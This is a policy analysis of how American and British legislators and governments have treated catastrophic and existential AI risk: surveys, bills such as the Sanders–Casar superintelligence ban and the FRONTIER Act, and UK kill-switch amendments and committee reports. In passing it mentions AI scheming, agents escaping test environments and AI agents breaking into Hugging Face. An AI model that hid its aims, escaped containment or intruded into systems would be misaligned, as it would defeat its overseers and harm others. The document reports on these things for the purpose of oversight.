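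The signatures are weak evidence of what parliamentarians as a whole believe. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, but those who agreed to meet may have been more open to the idea than their colleagues. The signatories come from several parties, and lgonza did not break them down further. The post's writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Even so, when the campaign began in December 2024, they knew of only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American Democrat Ted Lieu.

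In Congress, legislators often mix fear of AI with fear of China. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting an AI army that had escaped their control. He then turned immediately to China's push to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at the same hearing Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, took up a witness's warning that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

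Such hearings depend heavily on who testifies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Outside the hearings on extreme risk, members of Congress routinely invoked the rivalry with China by early 2026. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried that members kept doing so without a strategy, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

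### Two attempts to classify Congress

In 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur used public statements and bills to classify 256 members of Congress as generally positive about AI, generally critical of it, or mixed. She reported in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* that nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party took the opposite view.

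Mathur emailed every member to check her work. Staff for several Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and the number of Democrats in that category fell by about a dozen. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to describe its member as very positive. The final figures therefore partly reflect how offices wanted their members to look. They are also weak evidence of members' views on extinction, since a member could count as critical for a remark about privacy or for defending state regulation.

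*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, used one language model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. A second model scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how worried the member was about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how prominently China featured. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members.

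*What Washington Says About AGI* lists ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders as members of Congress who took AGI seriously. By its descriptions, nine of the Democrats and four of the Republicans showed at least some concern about safety, though some of these cases are doubtful. Five of the other six Republicans worried only about losing a race to China. This is the closest thing to a party breakdown of concern about extreme risk in Congress, but it is rough. The author called the scores noisy, and a commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a danger and still vote against every bill that addresses it. The post also predates the incidents and warnings of the following summer.

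### Surveys of elected officials

Surveys can reach legislators who have never spoken about AI in public, but the existing surveys are old and include few questions about extreme risk. The polling company YouGov questioned 108 British MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, an AI policy network. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23 percent said they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. DIGIT reported that 44 percent felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27 percent felt the reverse, and the rest were unsure. Many of the optimists may also have been uneasy about the pace, since 45 percent of the MPs thought AI was developing too quickly and only 22 percent disagreed, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*.

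Seven percent of Conservative MPs and 6 percent of Labour MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The fieldwork ended the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, and the 2024 general election has since replaced many of the MPs. There appears to be no later poll of MPs on AI. The New Zealand questionnaire from the same year as the poll did ask about out-of-control AI, but it went to parties rather than individual members.

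*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Among other questions, the surveys asked whether respondents agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

| Group | Agreed in 2022 | Agreed in 2023 |
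|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties in support for regulation halved in a year, from 32 points to 16, because Republican support rose much faster. Hatz and colleagues thought the release of ChatGPT was a likely reason but could not rule out others. Officials might have had privacy in mind, since the question was about regulation in general. Among the expected harms, 83 percent of officials named more surveillance and 69 percent named more misinformation. The question closest to existential risk was about the overall impact of AI up to 2100. Negative answers rose from 35 to 55 percent, but an official could give one without expecting a catastrophe.

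In a 2023 survey of local American officials, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, and disagreed more about policy. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in national parliaments in 2026 were already far apart on whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. The findings may differ because they cover different groups of politicians in different years, but the setting may also matter. A politician filling in a questionnaire can tick both the risks and the benefits, while one with a few minutes to speak in parliament has to choose which to mention, and will probably choose the one that suits the party.

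## Bills, votes and executive acts in the United States

Members of both American parties have proposed federal rules to prevent loss of control of AI, but Congress had passed none of the proposals in the table below by 1 December 2026. President Trump removed the requirements that Biden had placed on the most powerful models and has since relied on voluntary arrangements with AI companies. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 their leaders will choose which AI bills come to a vote.

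| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main measure | Stage | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (Republican) | Compulsory federal testing of the most powerful systems | Introduced September 2025 | 3 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn (Republican) | Federal testing, with national rules in place of differing state laws | Draft, March 2026 | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Incident reporting, with audits in a later draft | Introduced July 2026 | 2 |
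| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Introduced September 2026 | 3 |
| Six-principle framework | Cantwell (Democrat) | Enforceable standards and audits before release | Published principles | 2 |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Liability for harm that AI systems cause | Draft | 1 |

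### Trump's executive acts

Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025 and put nothing comparable in its place. In June 2026 he issued his own order on the most powerful models. Developers can now share frontier models with the government before releasing them to the public, but they do not have to, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that is in a hurry or expects bad results can therefore opt out.

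The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might find a danger that a company's own staff had missed or played down, but the accord gives the government no legal power to act on the finding.

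In September Trump announced plans for an AI Force and an AI "czar" to lead federal policy. He later called the body the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton to head it. Its approach to extreme risk will depend largely on what the president wants. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", in a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

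He said in the same speech that federal documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, inferred that he did not know "super intelligence" had a technical meaning. If officials follow the instruction, searches of federal documents for "super intelligence" will mostly return material about ordinary AI.

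The June order reaches step 2 on the four-step scale because it applies to frontier models. Three months after signing it, Trump called AI takeover a hoax. A government can evidently set up a procedure for the most powerful models even when its president rejects safety researchers' main reason for having one.

### Republican attempts to override state laws

Republican leaders have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, a policy known as preemption. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

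The count overstates Republican opposition to the moratorium, since Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Blackburn mainly objected that the moratorium would undo state protections for children and performers, so the vote is poor evidence of what Republican senators thought about catastrophic risk. It does show that the party was not united behind preemption.

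A House bill of September 2025 proposed a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists its referral to twelve committees but no vote. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework and argued that conflicting state laws would weaken the country in a "global AI race". A writer in The New American, a right-wing magazine, quoted the request and complained that state regulation was being called chaos while federal regulation was called unity.

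The effect of preempting state AI laws depends mainly on what, if anything, Congress puts in their place, so support for preemption is not by itself a position on existential risk. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers of frontier AI would lose some of the few binding rules they face. A strict national standard would instead subject them to tougher rules than most states impose now.

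### Republican bills on loss of control

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill on loss of control a year before the warnings of September 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy, which already looks after the country's nuclear weapons, 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, which it would then run. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the programme would test high-end systems for dangerous behaviour, and developers who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

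The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These operations are the additions and multiplications performed during training, and legislators use the total as a rough measure of how powerful a model will be. The measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Under the bill, Congress could approve a different definition if the energy secretary proposed one.

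Hawley's definition of the incidents that the programme should look for includes a loss-of-control scenario, a threat to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary turns a system into a weapon, and "scheming behavior", according to Congress Docket. Researchers use "scheming" to describe an AI system hiding its aims from the people supervising it. The bill reaches step 3 because it names a danger and requires a test for it, which neither party's 2024 platform did.

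Blackburn later adopted much the same programme. In December 2025 her office published a framework under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of loss of control. She kept the programme in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026. The draft barely reaches step 3, because collecting data on a danger is a weak measure against it. She also proposed in the draft to end "interstate chaos" in regulation, a phrase from its full title, so one Republican bill combines preemption with concern about loss of control.

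In September 2026, John Thune, who led the Republican majority and controlled the Senate's timetable, worked with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks. This is stronger evidence of the party's position than the statements of Hawley and Blackburn, who spoke as individuals. Thune lost control of the timetable in the November elections, before any such bill had become law. In the House, ten members from both parties asked their leaders in early September to speed up the pending AI bills, citing agents that had escaped from test environments.

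### The Sanders–Casar ban

The most drastic proposal came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

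According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text classes a system as superintelligent if it outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity also qualifies, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

The sponsors changed the wording of the first part in September. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Their 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changed these phrases to "exceeds" and "most domains". The new wording is narrower, because a system that only matched human performance would no longer qualify. It is still broader than the usual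 meaning of superintelligence, since a system need not far surpass the best humans. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. A court would have to settle that before it could convict anyone, and the answer could decide whether the ban covered systems already on sale.

According to the release, disempowering humanity would include overthrowing the federal government. That is less severe than extinction, and the fall of one government would not qualify as an existential catastrophe under the U.S. Code. Casar feared misuse by "the wrong humans" as well as rogue AI, so he may have had a coup in mind.

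One practical problem with banning superintelligence is that a developer might not know it had built one until too late. The sponsors deal with this partly by pausing development well below that level, for systems trained on 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, which is a tenth of Hawley's threshold. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second without interruption, would reach that total in about twelve days. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

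Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because a more efficient training method might let a dangerous model fall below the threshold and escape the pause. The bill therefore also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Casar described this as a ban on systems with those characteristics. The sponsors' release describes a milder approach to dangerous capabilities in general, in which the department would supervise their removal. Deception is the hardest of the three characteristics to police, because any system that can write fiction or play poker can probably deceive.

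The pause would begin at once and end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the law could not end the pause by neglecting the department, since leaving posts empty would prolong it. But AI companies would depend on how quickly the government could hire, and they would have a strong reason to lobby for quick and lenient rules.

After the pause, firms would submit their plans before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it, Roll Call reported. Any company that built or sold such systems would also need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compared with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's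 *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would be forced to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently cease business.

Opponents of a domestic pause ask what would happen if China carried on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the pause would not depend on either. Sanders answered the objection by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, saying that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, Trump could negotiate with Xi Jinping (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But Reagan did not stop building American missiles before he had a treaty, so the comparison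 supports negotiation more than it supports the pause.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill's likely support was still unclear when Axios published *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both versions were still in committee after the November elections. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for all three of the bill's main measures after the elections.

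Sanders had connected AI with wealth and jobs before he proposed the ban. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law covering workers, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity. The bill's findings list the personal fortunes of Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates alongside how much human work they expect machines to replace. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund. The September bill is the first of these proposals in which extinction is the main concern rather than one of several.

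### Standards, audits and liability

Other Democrats have mostly proposed regulating advanced AI without stopping it. In December 2025 House Democratic leaders set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, whose name reflects an interest in growth as well as harm. By late 2026 senior members were proposing tougher rules than the voluntary guidelines in the party's 2024 platform.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles. She wants enforceable safety standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Because the standards would be binding, her framework would meet the Center for AI Policy's criticism of the 2024 platform, but it would not ban any kind of system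 in advance. Whether it could prevent a catastrophe would depend on what the standards required and whether an auditor could stop a release.

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer in federal court if its AI system harmed them through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an act for which a human hacker could be prosecuted. Under a law like Trahan's, the victim of such a break-in could sue without having to identify an employee who intended it. The bill would leave state liability laws in force.

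Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they could be made to pay for. It works less well for extreme harm, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. A developer might still take more care over small failures and so avoid some large ones. The draft is at step 1 on the scale because it covers the harms of AI in general.

Democrats disagree about which of these methods to use. The National Law Review describes proposals ranging from technical standards to a federal charter like the one a bank needs, as well as disputes about liability and taxes. Most Democrats readily use the word "guardrails", which could describe any of these proposals.

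### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan's office has also summarised a larger draft in its *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary begins with a chapter on frontier models, which defines catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent organisations that would verify developers' work.

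Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revised version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also expand safety incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

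The new audits may make her bill stronger but less likely to pass. They would bring it closer to step 3, because recursive self-improvement is one of the main ways researchers expect people to lose control of AI. But if Obernolte withdrew, other Republicans would have less reason to support the bill, and a Senate majority alone cannot pass most bills.

The National Law Review lists the AI Kill Switch Act among the bipartisan proposals that Senate rules would favour, along with the FRONTIER Act and measures on children's safety. The AI Kill Switch Act's title suggests a way to shut down AI systems, which would address loss of control more directly than a reporting rule. How well it worked would depend on who could order a shutdown and whether the order could reach copies of a model running elsewhere.

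Some members are also preparing for AI incidents without waiting for Congress to agree on a law. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues reported that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to draw on contacts in industry and intelligence, find out why it happened and advise the House on how to respond.

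### Governors and state legislatures

States have gone further than Congress in making binding rules. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to the most powerful AI systems, so they are at step 2 or above. Republican-led Texas also has an AI law, but it mainly addresses ordinary harms such as discrimination and the encouragement of self-harm.

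In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up implementation of another California law, which calls for independent oversight of AI companies. That month Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, also a Democrat, announced a plan to regulate AI. The Los Angeles Times listed both among the possible 2028 presidential candidates who had hurried to show that they took the issue seriously. The measures are real, but they are weaker evidence of what the governors believe because both men may run for president.

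The Democrats won six more governorships in November, which will give them 30, and took full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues thought states might move faster than Congress. But many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, so the new state laws may have little to do with extreme risk.

### The Democratic agenda for January 2027

Sanders and Casar wanted their ban to be a top priority if the Democrats won Congress, but the party's leaders have chosen other subjects for the first votes. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has named health insurance subsidies, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), the war with Iran and Trump's tariffs. He also has five working groups preparing bills on living costs such as housing, energy, groceries and caregiving. The Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats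 will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* does not list AI among the early votes.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who has signed a statement on extinction risk, said the party would hold public hearings on AI and pass "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers". The newspaper reported that this would happen "at some point". Casar, writing to fellow progressives after the election, listed AI companies that put jobs and lives at risk among powerful business interests, alongside companies that use personal data to set prices.

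This order of business is good evidence that the leaders consider health care and living costs more urgent than AI, but weaker evidence that they do not take AI seriously. In the previous Congress, the House had already passed a bill to extend the insurance subsidies, so Democrats could bring it back quickly. Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and senior members had not agreed on a method. A better test will be whether AI bills reach the floor after the early votes.

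Democrats also disagree about who should write those bills. In October Jeffries did not rule out a select committee, a special panel that could deal with AI as a single subject. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own powers, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses. He lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for the leadership on 1 December, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted such a committee. The existing committees have expert staff, but a bill that several of them must consider can easily stall.

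The biggest obstacles are the Senate filibuster and a possible presidential veto. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. The Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans. On election night Trump posted a picture of a red hat with the word "Veto" on it. If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

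Adam Green, a co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, wants Democrats to abolish the filibuster, and Schumer has declined to say whether he would try. Without the filibuster, Democrats could pass an AI bill through the Senate on their own, but until at least January 2029 they would still need Republican votes for any measure that Trump strongly opposes, because he could veto it. A bill that Hawley or Thune could support has a better chance than the Sanders–Casar ban, unless another serious incident changes Republicans' minds.

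Hearings and subpoenas don't require Republican votes or the president's signature. According to the National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents, including cases of misaligned behaviour, to Congress within 48 hours of discovering them. From January they can back these requests with subpoenas. Records of what the companies knew, and when, could make it harder for either party to treat loss of control over AI as speculation.

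Democrats can also attach a measure to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence act. Congress passed its definitions of existential and catastrophic risk this way in 2022. In November 2026 Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported adding limits on exports of advanced chips to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's links with China. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence, but Johnson and Jeffries were responding to Chinese access to American chips. A law written for that purpose could slow development in China while leaving American companies free to continue.

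## Bills, committees and government policy in the United Kingdom

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass an AI law without opposition votes, which neither American party can currently do. Labour has had such a majority since July 2024 and promised binding rules for frontier AI in its manifesto, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. Individual MPs and peers have proposed a ban on superintelligence and an emergency power to shut down AI systems, and ministers rejected both in September. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might advance beyond human control. He proposed an international agreement but no new law on frontier AI.

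### The Conservatives under Sunak

Rishi Sunak's government took a leading international role on AI safety. In November 2023 it hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the AI Safety Institute (which Labour later renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. At home it avoided legislating. It set out general principles for AI and left existing regulators to apply them.

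Lord Harper, who served in that government, still defended this approach in June 2026, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposed a single regulator for AI. Relying on existing regulators makes sense for ordinary harms, since a medical regulator knows more about medical software than a new AI body would, but it suits frontier AI less well. A model that can give medical advice, write software and plan a cyberattack does not fall within one sector, and its most dangerous abilities may appear in training, before any hospital or bank has bought it.

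Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill (one from a member who is not a minister) to regulate AI on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the summit (Brown, *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, 2023). The following March, he told the Lords that it was "time to legislate and to lead" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). He reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, under a Labour government (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

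### Labour under Starmer

Keir Starmer's government never introduced the law on frontier AI that Labour had promised. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that he could not confirm when an AI bill would come, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). By February 2026 the government was saying it would legislate "where necessary" and "without stifling innovation", in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026). This was a retreat from the manifesto, in which Labour had already judged a law necessary for the most powerful models.

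Ministers also tended to answer questions about extreme risk by describing rules for ordinary uses of AI. In another exchange on Westminster Brief, an MP cited warnings of existential risk and asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments. The minister replied that regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use" and mentioned new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but neither would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

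Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he quoted the manifesto promise to regulate a handful of companies and argued that keeping it meant making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. A ban would go well beyond that promise, since a government can regulate the companies without banning what they are trying to build.

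Parliament's slowness was another difficulty. Darren Jones, then Starmer's chief secretary, complained in May 2026 that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years, according to LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act took 14 months. Jones nevertheless felt "perfectly able" to protect the public with legislation that also favoured innovation. In September 2026, after leaving office, he asked Burnham for a treaty on superintelligence.

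### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced his own bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. A May 2026 copy of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets out the details, though the September text may differ in places.

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) gives almost the same wording for the bill as introduced. Under this definition, a court would not have to decide whether a system was cleverer than a person, which is one of the harder questions under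 the Sanders–Casar bill in the United States. But "circumvent" is broad, so a system that was excellent only at hacking might qualify if it could get past the police and do enough damage.

The definition describes a loss of control, but its threshold is damage to one country's security rather than human extinction. The definition and the ban together put the bill at step 3 on the four-step scale.

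Like the Sanders–Casar bill, the draft would apply before anyone has built a superintelligence, through rules on three kinds of "precursor". One is resources, starting with computing power. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report suspected offences. Another is skills that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, each without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data.

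The third kind covers research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft lists only one, AI that does AI research with "material autonomy", and bans it outright. A similar law in the United States could affect work that leading companies are already doing.

Under the draft, developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. Good intentions would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. A court would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work had materially improved one of the precursor skills, which could make the ban much wider than its title suggests. A model that gets better at writing software will probably also get better at breaking into it, so a company that wanted to sell a model's coding ability might have to show that it had taken proper care over the model's hacking ability.

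Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would have to order the destruction of the models and equipment involved unless it needed them as evidence. The home secretary could send inspectors, suspend a company's work and issue emergency directions lasting up to six months, even to a company that had broken no rule. The ban would also bind the government.

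The criminal law would cover only work with a substantial part carried out in the United Kingdom. It could restrain Google DeepMind's staff in London but not a company that worked entirely in California or Shenzhen. The home secretary would therefore have to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold ministerial meetings at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament. A government that disliked the idea could probably meet these duties with little effort, because the law could not require the negotiations to succeed.

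### Support for the bill, and the refusal

In a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal in September, Sobel said about 50 colleagues backed the bill. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a treaty. The signatories included John McDonnell of Labour, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fifteen were former ministers, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). Stan lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians among the signatories but does not say how many came from each party.

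On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Ministers later said the bill was not the right approach. Private members' bills rarely become law even without government opposition, because they get little parliamentary time.

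The Commons was due to give Sobel's bill its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day, but MPs probably did not debate the bill, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

At the party conference that autumn, Labour's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason for not legislating. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

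Neither part of this argument holds up well. A shortage of data centres is an obstacle but does not amount to a ban, and Labour is encouraging companies to build more. On copyright, the lawyer John Buyers told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers can train on licensed material, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. The courts have hardly tested the point. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

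### The "kill switch" amendments

Sobel and ControlAI had tried a smaller measure before the ban. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres and AI models to be shut down as a last resort, as lgonza reported. More than ten MPs supported it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defined superintelligence partly by an ability to "escape human oversight".

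In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar amendment in the Lords. He thought the government lacked clear authority to order a shutdown, and wanted it to have that power in emergencies where a model malfunctions. According to the law firm writing on Mondaq, the Lords proposals could extend to closing premises, and would apply where a data centre or AI system posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

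The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a British switch could stop a rogue system running abroad, but a weaker one to Clement-Jones, who was asking for a power over systems within the minister's reach. Shutting down a British data centre that was running a dangerous model would remove the copy there, though other copies might remain elsewhere.

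Officials said they were still considering targeted measures. Peers could put the amendment to a vote anyway, but a government with a Commons majority can normally reverse a defeat in the Lords.

### Two committees ask for a law

Two parliamentary committees recommended AI legislation that autumn. Such committees have members from several parties, so their reports show what politicians from different parties can agree on, but the reports do not commit any party to a position.

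The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called on 14 September for an AI bill and a single regulator. Its members wanted tougher duties for riskier systems and a complete ban on uses incompatible with human rights. They complained that current law focuses on people who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators cannot test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*.

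The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, focused mainly on privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, but it had also looked at more extreme dangers. A transcript of one hearing shows that members asked what it would mean for the human race if AI began to redesign itself, and then heard from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Sobel was involved in the report, the ban and the first kill-switch amendment, so they are not fully independent of one another.

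In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which deals more directly with frontier AI. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to a summary by SCL, an organisation for technology lawyers. Under the proposal, a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept.

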